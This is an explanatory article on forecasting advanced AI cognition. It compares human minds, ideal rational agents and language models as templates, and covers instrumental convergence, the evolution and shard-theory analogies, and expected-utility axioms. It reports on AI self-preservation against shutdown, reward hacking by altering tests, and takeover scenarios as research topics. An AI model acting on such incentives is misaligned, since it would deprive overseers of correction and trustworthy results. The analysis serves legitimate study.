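# Predicting how advanced AI will think: people, ideal rational agents and language models as guides

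## What is being predicted, and from what

Predicting how advanced AI will think is a branch of AI forecasting. It covers what a system would aim at, how it would weigh its options and which mistakes it would make. Nobody can yet study these systems, so forecasters have to extrapolate from something else, called a *template* (some authors say "anchor"). At first the two main templates were the human mind, the only general intelligence anyone had observed, and the ideal rational agent, a theoretical figure that always chooses well given its goals and beliefs. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text, later gave forecasters working systems to extrapolate from and a good deal of evidence about the two older templates.

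The choice of template changes what a forecaster expects. Suppose a company puts a future AI system in charge of its warehouses. A forecaster who has people in mind expects the system to have habits, mixed motives and blind spots, as a human manager would. One who has the ideal agent in mind expects the system to judge every obstacle, including the company's attempts to switch it off, only by its effect on the system's goal. One who has used language models for a year may expect months of competent work and then a mistake that no human manager would make.

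### Dates, strength and kind of thinking

Most public argument about the future of AI concerns dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions into four classes: dated milestones, conditional scenarios ("if someone builds this, that will follow"), plans for building AI, and a mixed class of general claims about AI and the obstacles to it. One example in the last class is the claim that AIs of almost any design will show certain dangerous behaviours, which is a forecast about how AIs will think and has no date.

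*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines how much more capable than people AIs can become, and how much time and how many resources that would take. Somebody could answer both questions correctly without knowing how the resulting system thinks. For example, a chess program can reach grandmaster strength by searching enormous numbers of positions, or by searching few and judging them with a network that has learned from past games. The two programs might arrive in the same year and win equally often, but they would lose in different ways.

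Dates are relevant to how AI will think in one respect, because the order in which machines learn skills can test predictions based on the human mind. For example, a forecaster who expects machines to fold laundry before they prove theorems, because people find laundry easier, is making such a prediction.

Some arguments that seem to be about something else also rely on an unstated template. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that no machine could match a human mind. Any consistent formal system that contains arithmetic has a true sentence it cannot prove, called its Gödel sentence, and Lucas thought a person could see that this sentence is true. Armstrong and colleagues found that Lucas had to assume that a real program on a real computer behaves more like a logically omniscient formal agent than like a human being. They identified this assumption as the real point of disagreement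 but did not claim it was false.

### The trouble with "human-level"

The systems at issue are *human-level-plus*, meaning at least as capable as people across most cognitive work and more capable in some of it. The "plus" is there because "human-level" alone describes real systems poorly: current models have a *jagged profile*, a mix of superhuman and subhuman abilities that no person has.

Suppose an average person scores 100 on each of ten abilities, and an AI system scores 300 on six of them and 40 on the other four. The system's average is 196, nearly twice the person's, but it is much worse than the person at four of the abilities. By the time engineers have raised those four scores to 100, the other six will probably have risen too. The first system that is at least as good as a person at everything is therefore likely to be far better at most things, and there may never be a system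 that is about as good as a person all round.

A comparison with humans also has to specify which human. *A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human abilities that psychologists developed from test results. It then adapts tests designed for people to assess AI models. The models it assessed did well in areas that rely on stored knowledge but had critical deficits in more basic abilities.

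In early 2026 the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argued that LLMs had already reached human-level intelligence. Readers of a philosophy blog criticized the claim in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* One thought that peak human performance was an equally reasonable bar. Another complained that the article excused AI from matching number theorists at number theory because no person masters every discipline, while ignoring the memory, data and energy that AI has and no person does. A third objected to the definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. This reader pointed out that a big enough look-up table of stored replies could pass any test taken at a keyboard, even though nobody would call the table intelligent.

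That last objection is old, and philosophers still dispute what it proves about the word "intelligence". It matters to forecasters because two systems that have given the same answers on every test so far may behave differently in the first situation the tests left out, and what they do there depends on how they produce their answers.

Researchers can measure an AI system against human abilities without expecting it to think like a human. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework from Google DeepMind that describes systems by comparing them with human cognitive abilities. When Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in a post of the same name, they noted a lack of empirical tools for making this comparison and opened a public competition to build some.

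### Two ways of laying out the options

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig open their standard AI textbook with the best-known map of the field. Their grid sorts definitions of AI by whether the standard of success is human performance or rationality, and whether that standard applies to thought or behaviour.

| | Human standard | Rational standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Does the program reason by the steps people take? | Does the program draw correct inferences? |
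| **Behaviour** | Can a questioner tell its replies from a person's? (the Turing test) | Does it act for the best expected outcome? |

Researchers have worked in all four cells. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cared more about whether their General Problem Solver of 1961 took its steps in the same order as human subjects than whether it got the right answers. But most of the field settled in the bottom right cell because, according to Russell and Norvig, rationality has a precise mathematical definition that applies to any task, whereas human behaviour suits one particular environment. They add that aeronautical engineers achieved flight after they stopped imitating birds. They acknowledge that perfect rationality is unattainable in any complicated environment because the computation would take too long, but they keep it as a starting point for analysis.

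The grid describes what researchers were trying to build. Forecasters adopted its two columns as templates for their predictions, which can be wrong because a field can aim to build rational agents and end up with something else.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) addresses the forecasting question directly, and begins by warning against using humans as the model for other minds. Even two people who seem as different as Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill had nearly identical brains and are close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. Bostrom sees no reason to expect human-like motives outside that small human cluster. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

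If that is right, then learning that a system is very intelligent tells a forecaster nothing about what it is after. Bostrom still thinks prediction is possible, by at least three routes:

- **Design.** If the builders are competent enough to give the system a stable goal of their choosing, expect it to pursue that goal, and to do so more resourcefully the more intelligent it is.
- **Inheritance.** If the builders make the system directly from a human mind, as in a high-fidelity software copy of a brain, it may keep that person's motives. Bostrom urges caution here, since copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
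- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A system that still exists next year can do more for its goal next year, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own survival. The same goes for keeping its present goals intact. This is the claim of *instrumental convergence*.

The inheritance route uses the human template, while the other two use the rational agent because both depend on the system being good at achieving its goals. Bostrom expects the convergence route to work better as intelligence rises, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the reasons that apply to it.

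LLMs do not fit neatly into this scheme. Their developers do not program a goal into them or build them from a scan of a brain. But LLMs learn from a vast amount of human writing, which might be a weak form of inheritance or might pass on little more than a way of speaking.

### Predicting the win without the moves

The *rational-agent abstraction* is the practice of predicting what a system will do from its goals and beliefs alone, assuming that it chooses well, without modelling its mechanism. Chess is the usual example. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, asks what it means for him to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better player than some lesser grandmaster. He can't foresee either player's moves, and in any position his best guess for both is the move that looks strongest to him. But he can predict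 that Kasparov will win. He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city, where he can't predict each turn but still expects to arrive at the airport.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the point more precise using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that played Kasparov. Suppose an observer playing against Deep Blue assigns a probability to each move it might make in every position. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer has identical expectations of the two players' individual moves, but very different expectations of how their games will end, because the observer knows that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, the observer should expect to do worse than before, because the program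 has probably found something better than the observer could see. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the observer need not worry, because a move that looked bad and was picked at random probably is bad.

Dennett (1971) gave a general account of this well before Deep Blue. *Intentional Systems* described three stances that an opponent could take towards a chess computer. The *physical stance* predicts its moves from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature. The *design stance* predicts them from the program, assuming that the parts work as intended. The *intentional stance* ignores both and predicts that the machine will make the most rational move, given its goals, the rules and the information it has. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program, so an opponent could use only the intentional stance.

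Dennett called such predictions precarious. They fail when the predictor is wrong about the system's goals or information, when several moves are equally good, or when the predictor is too weak a player to find the best one. They also fail whenever the system's design has a flaw, which a predictor using only the intentional stance cannot foresee.

Chess also makes the method look better than it is, because the rules define winning and the forecaster therefore already knows the goal. A future AI system's goal is uncertain, so forecasters rely heavily on instrumental convergence, which is meant to allow some predictions without knowing the goal.

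People predict animals, other people and firms in the same way. As Dennett observes, anyone who sees a mouse with a cat on one side and cheese on the other knows which way it will run, because they assume the mouse is sensible. Economists predict firms as if each had calculated how to maximise its expected returns, though they know that managers do not actually do this calculation. Similarly, good billiard players do not solve equations, but they play much as someone who could solve them would, or they would not be good players. A further argument, from selection, is that firms which stray too far from maximising returns go out of business. Expected utility theory formalises this abstraction as an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value.

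Cognitive scientists use the abstraction to find out where it fails. In the *rational analysis* that the psychologist John Anderson proposed in 1990, a researcher specifies a person's goal and environment, derives the best possible behaviour, and compares it with what people do. Later versions add the limits of the human mind, such as the time and effort that computation takes, and assume that people make near-optimal use of what they have. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, argues that the mismatches are what make the method useful, because each one is a clue to some unknown constraint. The researcher builds the constraint into the model, derives a new optimum and looks for the next mismatch, much as astronomers after Newton learned from the gaps between calculated and observed orbits.

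The two older templates, people and ideal rational agents, partly agree, because the rational-agent model predicts people tolerably well for many purposes. Where it fails, we can learn something about human minds in particular. A forecaster can likewise ask for which purposes an AI system is close enough to rational, and how it departs from rationality.

### How a language model is made

In *pretraining*, the first stage, engineers collect a vast body of text, most of it written by people, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then scores the prediction by its *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.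 The program adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network can lower its loss by learning grammar, facts, and how an angry customer or a careless student is likely to go on. At this stage it mostly continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would.

*Post-training* turns the network into a usable product. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers, then with rewards. Some rewards come from human ratings, or from a second model trained to imitate the raters. Others come from tasks that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass tests. Whatever the network did before a high reward becomes more likely. This training produces a *persona*, the character that the model presents, usually a helpful assistant. It sometimes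 also produces *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by altering the tests.

Since late 2024, many models have also written out long *reasoning* before they answer. Developers reward correct final answers during training, so lines of reasoning that tend to end in correct answers become more common. Reading this text helps researchers a great deal, but it may not be a faithful record of what produced the answer.

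Developers make an *agent* by connecting the model to tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, sometimes for hours. "Agent" here means only that the system acts, which is much less than the word implies in "rational agent".

The software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. Researchers therefore have to look at how much the answers vary as well as at what the model does on average.

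Each of the older templates fits part of this process. Pretraining rewards imitating people, which is a reason to expect human-like thinking. Post-training rewards results, however the model gets them, which is closer to the conditions under which economists expect firms to look rational. Forecasters disagree about which stage matters more as systems improve, and some, including the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, have put numerical weights on the templates.

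## Arguments from the human mind and its evolution

The simplest reason to predict AI from people is that we have no other general intelligence to study. Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring how people remember, plan, learn and make mistakes. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on findings about human experts. Sotala would have preferred a precise theory of how any system acquires cognitive abilities, but AI research had not produced one.

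People and neural networks also face similar problems. A doctor looking at a rash and a network processing a photograph of it can't consider every possibility, so both rely on patterns learned from earlier cases. Engineers used to choose which features of the data a program should use, but deep networks find useful features during training, much as a trainee doctor does over the years. Sotala sees another parallel in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards to estimate how valuable situations are and then acts to bring about valuable ones. Divers similarly learn what a good dive feels like and adjust their movements to get that feeling again.

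Brains and machines both have limited resources for computation, and Sotala thinks this pushes them towards the same shortcuts. A human expert has learned the smallest set of cues that is enough for a good decision. An AI system could take in more data, but data the decision doesn't need would bring no benefit, so at least some of the system's internal models should come to resemble an expert's. This argument is weaker where the same task takes different amounts of time or effort for a brain and a machine. A computer can quickly process ten thousand pages that no doctor could read before answering a patient, so the least demanding method that works may be different for each.

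### Taking the limits off a human expert

Sotala studies how people become good at things, lists what limits them, and asks which of those limits a machine would share. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from few observations, which actions will best serve one's goals.

Experts seldom do this by weighing options. Sotala relies here on the psychologist Gary Klein, who described a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor they had been standing on collapsed into a burning basement he had not known about. He first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. Klein argues that the scene did not match the lieutenant's stored pattern of kitchen fires. When no pattern fits and there is time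 to think, experts mentally simulate how the situation arose and what each possible action would do.

People build up these patterns through practice, but only if they find out how well they did. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters become good at their jobs. Parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts mostly do not, because their cases vary too much or they never learn whether they were right. Some fields are also too chaotic for anyone to learn to predict.

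Sotala then goes through the limits:

- **Working memory.** Klein found that people's mental simulations usually contain about three causal factors and six steps. One professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Computer models already handle thousands of variables, so Sotala expects AI systems to run far larger simulations, and to correct them when a prediction fails.
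- **Attention.** In a forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, teams were more accurate than individuals with similar training. Sotala thinks they benefited from following several lines of enquiry at once, although every member had to read much of the same material. A machine with several streams of attention could share what each one found immediately.
- **Learning speed.** The width of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of nerve signals all constrain human intelligence. Sotala sees no reason why the benefits of greater intelligence should run out at exactly the level these constraints allow.
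- **Feedback.** Chess players improve by guessing a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up. Sotala suggests that an AI could learn about people in the same way, from the vast record of their conversations online.

The last suggestion is close to pretraining, and Sotala made it before large language models existed. His evidence on working memory is less secure. He points out that human working memory is not like computer memory, which engineers can enlarge by adding chips. People may differ in working memory because some are better at separating relevant information from irrelevant, which would depend on how the brain is organised. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, also says that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. If so, enlarging working memory is not enough to produce a more capable mind.

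On learning speed, Sotala cites a long-running American study of exceptionally able young people. Within the top 1 percent of ability, 32 percent of the most able quarter later earned doctorates, compared with 20 percent of the least able quarter, and 7.5 percent held patents, compared with 3.8 percent. These figures suggest that greater ability continues to bring advantages throughout the human range, but they don't cover ability beyond it. Some of the difference may also come from the opportunities that high scores bring.

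The system Sotala predicts is still recognisably an expert. It can't work out a complete plan for world conquest in advance, because nobody can predict that far ahead. But it notices more than a human expert, learns faster, and revises its plans as events unfold.

### Machines that resemble people by design

The human mind is most useful as a guide to AI when engineers deliberately copy the human brain. The economist Robin Hanson based *The Age of Em* (2016) on brain emulations, the software copies of particular people's brains that Bostrom had in mind for his inheritance route. An accurate copy would think as the original person does, so Hanson could use ordinary economics and psychology to predict how emulations would work and compete. Much of what is strange in his forecast comes from how easily emulations could be copied and how fast they could run. For example, a firm could hire one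 excellent lawyer and make a thousand copies of her the same day.

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects a looser resemblance. He predicts what he calls brain-like AGI, a future kind of AI that can invent science and technology and complete large projects using the same algorithmic tricks as human brains. Its designers would not need to copy anyone's brain, imitate the electrical spikes of neurons, rerun evolution or give the AI human drives.

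Byrnes's template covers how the system learns and plans, but not its desires. He thinks human desires ultimately come from reward signals, which the hypothalamus and brainstem largely control. Eating when hungry is rewarding, for example, and pain is punishing. A brain-like AI would get its desires from a reward function that programmers write.

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An onlooker with no social drives learns that people in this queue get ice cream after a few minutes. This helps an onlooker who already likes ice cream, but it creates no new desire to join the queue. Most people also react to Ahmed himself. They feel sorry for him if he looks sad, or want to do what he is doing because they like him. Byrnes attributes these reactions to innate social instincts, and says nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would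 produce them in a machine. Without them, he expects a brain-like AI to exploit people as it would any other part of its surroundings.

Forecasters who start from the human mind can therefore predict that advanced AI will be very unlike people. This prediction depends largely on whether Byrnes is right that competent behaviour in brains comes entirely from reinforcement learning. Someone who thinks people also pick up their concern for others just by living among them will be less worried.

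### A sample of one

Eight billion people amount to only one example of general intelligence, because they share the same basic brain design and evolutionary history. They also all sleep, get bored and care what others think of them. Some of these traits may come with any general intelligence and others from being a primate, but studying more people will not show which are which.

Bostrom argues that human minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, which makes them a less reliable guide to how an AI will think. Most forecasters now avoid assuming that an AI will fear death or want friends, but more abstract assumptions are harder to notice. For example, a forecaster may take for granted that an AI will plan by sketching a promising outline and then filling in the details. This seems sensible, but the forecaster has only seen people plan this way. Such assumptions are safer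 when they have independent support, such as a proof that any efficient planner must work that way.

Vinding rejects the stronger claim, made by some writers, that advanced AI will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and therefore no science, while people have both, and he thinks a species can go from having none to having some only once. He quotes Hanson, who argued that goldfish don't understand us because they can't understand anything abstractly. People can think abstractly, and they already have theories of computation, economics and games that apply to many kinds of mind.

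This is a good reply to the claim that we could understand nothing about such a system, but it doesn't help us predict the system's goals. Economists can predict that a system with limited resources will have to make trade-offs, but they would need to know its goals to predict which ones.

Vinding also argues that human abilities vary more widely than people assume, which would make humans a more informative sample. His example is chess. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner might score 300, while Magnus Carlsen reached 2882, the highest rating any person has achieved. The best possible player would score an estimated 3600 or so. The gap between the beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and perfect play. Vinding admits that chess is only one limited game. It is also unusual in that near-perfect players mostly draw with each other,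 which stops ratings from rising much further, whereas scientific research has no obvious ceiling of this kind.

His point about culture is more relevant to the human template. The earliest humans presumably had about the same potential to learn physics as people do now, but there was no physics for them to learn. Much of what forecasters call the human mind is therefore what a brain can do after twenty years of learning from other people. A language model is trained on a large share of what those people wrote, but it doesn't have a human brain or spend twenty years learning from them.

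Even a machine that worked exactly like a person would soon be in a situation no person has been in. Its owners could run it faster, give it more memory, or copy a useful habit of thought into ten thousand other machines. It could also get feedback that no human gets. A scientist who chooses a line of research at thirty may die before anyone knows whether the choice was good, so people get little practice at making such choices. A system that ran for centuries, or ran many research programmes at once, could learn from the results.

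People are therefore a problematic guide to advanced AI whether or not it works like them internally. If it does, engineers can probably scale it up until it is far from anything psychologists have studied. If it doesn't, we can't understand it by consulting our own minds, as we usually do with other minds. We understand someone's trip to the shops, for example, because shops and money mean roughly the same to them as to us.

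### Assuming a machine will act like a machine

Forecasters who stop assuming that AI will think like a human may instead assume that it will think like a stereotypical machine. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the website for their book about AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that this is just as much of a mistake. They reject the idea that AIs will take revenge for unpaid work, because it assumes that AIs have human feelings about fairness. They also reject the idea that an AI would blindly follow an instruction until it had wiped out humanity, never realising that people wanted something else, because a system that was good at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant. They do think that AI is likely to wipe out humanity, but because it won't care what people want.

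They use Garry Kasparov's story to show how the machine stereotype misleads people. In 1989 Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence required intuition and imagination. In 1996 Deep Blue gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage that Kasparov thought no computer could see. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the rematch a year later.

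Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov was imagining a human player with the intuition taken out. Deep Blue lacked intuition and judged positions by fairly simple rules, but it looked so far ahead that its choices still reflected the long-term effects of a pawn sacrifice. It also had no love of chess and didn't need it, whereas a human player who lost that love would probably get much worse.

Deep Blue also counts against Sotala's assumption that superintelligent systems will depend on something like an expert's mental representations. He expects this partly because nobody had offered a serious alternative account of how expertise could work, but Deep Blue provides one, at least for chess. It is unclear how far this generalises, because a chess program can calculate the exact result of every move, while a firefighter or a diplomat has nothing comparable to search through. In a footnote to the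 essay on If Anyone Builds It, the two writers accept that Kasparov was partly right. Today's best chess programs combine search with neural networks that evaluate a position without looking ahead, and they are much stronger than Deep Blue.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise looking at how an AI is made and how it behaves. That is sensible, but engineers who know every step of the training procedure still cannot tell from it what goals a system will end up with. To address that question, Yudkowsky and Soares too use an analogy.

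### Is training like evolution or like a lifetime?

One argument draws an analogy with natural selection. Evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving copies of their genes. Humans came to enjoy sex and sweet food, and used their intelligence to invent contraception and artificial sweeteners. People understand what evolution selected them for, but hardly anyone adopts it as a goal.

Since training a network also works through many small adjustments, Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a trained system will care about things that happened to coincide with high scores during training. Once it is powerful enough to have new options, it may pursue those things in ways its developers would hate.

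Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks the analogy fails because evolution works on two levels. His main target is the idea that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead while methods of controlling AI fail to keep up, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had prepared for. (The "sharp left turn" in his title is this leap.) Pope explains the human case as follows:

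1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they have learned is lost when they die. Evolution then makes one small change to the genes of the next generation.
2. If a brain updates itself twice a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes.
3. Culture allows people to pass on some of what they have learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times faster than evolution could manage.

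On this account, humans advanced rapidly because culture suddenly put to use a vast amount of learning that had previously been wasted. AI developers have no such waste to recover, because they adjust the network itself at every step instead of training billions of learners and then deleting them all.

Pope applies the same reasoning to goals. Evolution could influence people's choices only indirectly, by shaping genes that build a brain with certain rewards, from which the brain then learns. Genetic fitness is not one of those rewards, so it is unsurprising that people don't pursue it. Pope thinks we can't infer from this whether a system trained directly on a reward will learn what the reward was meant to teach. He thinks the learning a person does in their lifetime is a better comparison.

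Pope and Alex Turner had already built a theory of human values, *shard theory*, on this comparison in 2022. In their account, when a baby reaches for a bottle and tastes juice, the sweetness sets off a reward signal in the brain that strengthens whatever mental activity led to the reaching. After many repetitions the baby has a small piece of decision-making machinery, or "shard", that becomes active when juice is nearby and pushes the baby towards getting some. Other shards form around parents, praise and play. An adult's values are the whole collection of shards, and each decision depends on which ones the situation activates and how strong they are.

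In this theory, reward shapes a person's values, but the person need not want reward itself. For example, most people believe that heroin would feel extremely good but have no wish to try it. They have never formed a heroin shard, and their existing shards favour their health, work and families. Turner and Pope expect something similar in AI systems that learn from reward. Such a system would have many values that depend on context, and would not simply try to maximise its reward.

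To see what each comparison predicts, suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant by rewarding it whenever customers rate a conversation highly.

| | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| **What the assistant comes to value** | Something that went with high ratings, such as messages that sound grateful | Many things at once, such as calming angry people, finding lost orders and flattering customers who respond to it |
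| **What it does with much more power** | Finds the most efficient source of grateful messages, which may not involve customers | Carries its old habits into new situations that resemble the old ones |
| **What the company should worry about** | Good behaviour in training tells it little about the assistant's real goal | It may have rewarded bad habits, such as flattery, along with good ones |

The two comparisons lead to different conclusions about how far the assistant's values will be from what the company intended, and about whether good behaviour during training is evidence of good behaviour later. Neither predicts that the assistant will care about ratings as such.

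### Where each comparison breaks down

Pope makes a strong case that ordinary training is unlike evolution. He argues that to reproduce what happened with humans, developers would have to build a learner inside their system, give it an objective that left out everything they cared about, optimise it about a billion times as much as the outer training process did, and never supervise it. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps, and concludes that other carmakers have nothing to learn from its accidents.

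Pope's treatment of contraception is less convincing. He regards ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs, because people today grow up in the modern world and learn their values there, rather than being trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. But many of the women who took the contraceptive pill when it arrived in the 1960s had grown up without it. Their situation changed within a single lifetime, and they used the pill for purposes they already had. Pope could reply that people never stop learning, and that those women had never been aiming at genetic fitness.

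The reply is fair, but it doesn't explain where the brain's rewards came from. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced a brain that finds sweetness and sex rewarding. These rewards were decent stand-ins for reproduction for a long time, but they no longer are. Developers who write a reward function also have to find a stand-in for what they want. Byrnes mentions a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. The evolution analogy is still a useful warning about choosing rewards, even if Pope is right that it is a poor guide to how a network learns from them.

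Pope's argument also depends on how developers trained AI when he was writing. A system that kept learning for months after release and passed its knowledge on to its successors would be more like a human culture. Byrnes expects future AI to have this kind of open-ended learning. Pope accepts that AI could still advance quickly if systems did AI research or gathered and refined their own training data. He considers the work on training data riskier, because current models get their values much more from data than from architecture, and repeated rounds of refinement could lead them away from values that people can live with. He still expects the change to be less abrupt than it was for humans, because AI has no billionfold store of wasted learning that could suddenly be put to use.

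Comparing AI training to a human lifetime of learning has a different weakness. Children are born with drives that evolution has already shaped, including whatever makes them care about other people. An AI system has only the rewards that its developers provide, so children mostly turning out reasonably kind is weak evidence that AI will. Byrnes gives the example of psychopaths, whose underlying drives differ from most people's. Psychologists tried to teach them to care about others, using lessons that work on most people, but ended up making them better at faking empathy.

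Language models also learn from people in a way that no child does, because pretraining turns the text a network observes directly into behavior. A child who hears a new word has to work out how to say it and has to want to say it. People also choose whom to copy. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, or avoid it because someone she despises does. A pretrained network continues text in either person's style without needing a desire to imitate them.

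Byrnes estimates that imitation explains 99 percent of the competent behaviour of current language models, and he illustrates this with a partly invented example. An untrained network might have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ of writing out a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1 percent, training on human or AI ratings to 1 percent, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30 percent. Pretraining would then account for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in the total increase, or about 95 percent. This is a little less than Byrnes's own figure, but the numbers in the example are guesses and his point doesn't depend on them.

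If he is right, the lifetime comparison may predict today's language models fairly well, but for the wrong reason. Their human-like habits would come mostly from learning to continue human writing, and owe little to anything like a childhood. Experiments can test this explanation. Pope says in a note that he does not find human learning all that informative about AI, only far more informative than evolution, which he considers a very low bar.

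Byrnes's estimate could also go out of date. It depends on systems getting most of their ability from imitating human writing and little from reward, and he warns that this may stop being true as developers train more heavily on tasks with checkable answers. As more of a system's ability comes from reward, forecasters can predict less about its behavior from its training on human writing.

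## Do agents that break the rules of rational choice lose out?

As AI systems gain more of their ability from training on reward and less from human writing, forecasters need a guide that does not depend on where the ability came from. The ideal rational agent might be one. The usual argument for it, the *coherence argument*, is that agents whose choices break certain rules lose things they value, so capable agents will come to obey those rules. An agent that obeys all of them behaves like an *expected utility maximiser*, the formal version of the ideal agent.

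### Four axioms and a scale of value

The rules come from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery with a probability of 1. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. The agent strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, if X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. If both hold, it is indifferent. The lottery pX + (1−p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

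| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both) | The agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good. |
| **Transitivity** | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Its preferences form a ranking and never run in a circle. |
| **Independence** | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z | Mixing the same chance of some third thing into both options does not change which one it prefers. |
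| **Continuity** | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q between 0 and 1, pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z | It will risk the worst outcome for a good enough chance of the best one, but not for a poor chance. |

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if somebody could give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find a lottery's expected utility, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

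EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Lisbon to one in Leeds, and Leeds to staying at home. We can assign Lisbon a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. To find the utility of Leeds, we offer the agent a choice between Leeds for certain and a lottery that gives Lisbon with probability p and home otherwise. The agent takes the lottery when p is high and Leeds when p is low, and is indifferent at some value in between. If that value is 0.6, Leeds has a utility of 0.6. A forecaster can use these utilities to predict choices that nobody has observed. For example, an even chance of Leeds or home has an expected utility of 0.3, so the agent should prefer a 35 percent chance of Lisbon and home otherwise.

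The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer. The agent doesn't need to do any arithmetic, because the theorem is only about whether its choices fit the numbers. The theorem is useful in practice because it makes preferences easy to describe. For example, ten outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries, and one number for each outcome is enough to determine the agent's preference between any two of them.

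### Going round in circles

The theorem gives no reason to expect a real agent to satisfy the axioms. To supply one, writers turn to *money pumps*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which breaks transitivity. It owns A and will pay 1 dollar to swap what it has for something it prefers.

1. It pays 1 dollar to swap A for C.
2. It pays 1 dollar to swap C for B.
3. It pays 1 dollar to swap B for A.

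The agent has A again, is 3 dollars poorer, and would make the same trades once more. A hundred rounds would cost it 300 dollars. No set of numerical values fits its choices, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

An agent with circular preferences can lose money even if nobody is trying to cheat it. In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an agent prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. It takes three taxis at 50 dollars each and ends up where it started, 150 dollars poorer. Decision theorists call this a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another strategy, here staying at home, was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

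In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example that doesn't involve circular preferences. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. He can pay 1 million dollars for a liver transplant that saves one child, or 100,000 dollars for a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant instead of ten such machines, he saves 29 fewer lives for the same money. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to act as if he had put a single price on a life. For example, he might buy everything that saves lives for under 500,000 dollars each and nothing that costs more per life. He may never have thought of that figure, and he might find the idea offensive.

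The argument for independence uses a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised. In Yudkowsky's version, people choose between these gambles:

- **1A:** 1 million dollars for certain.
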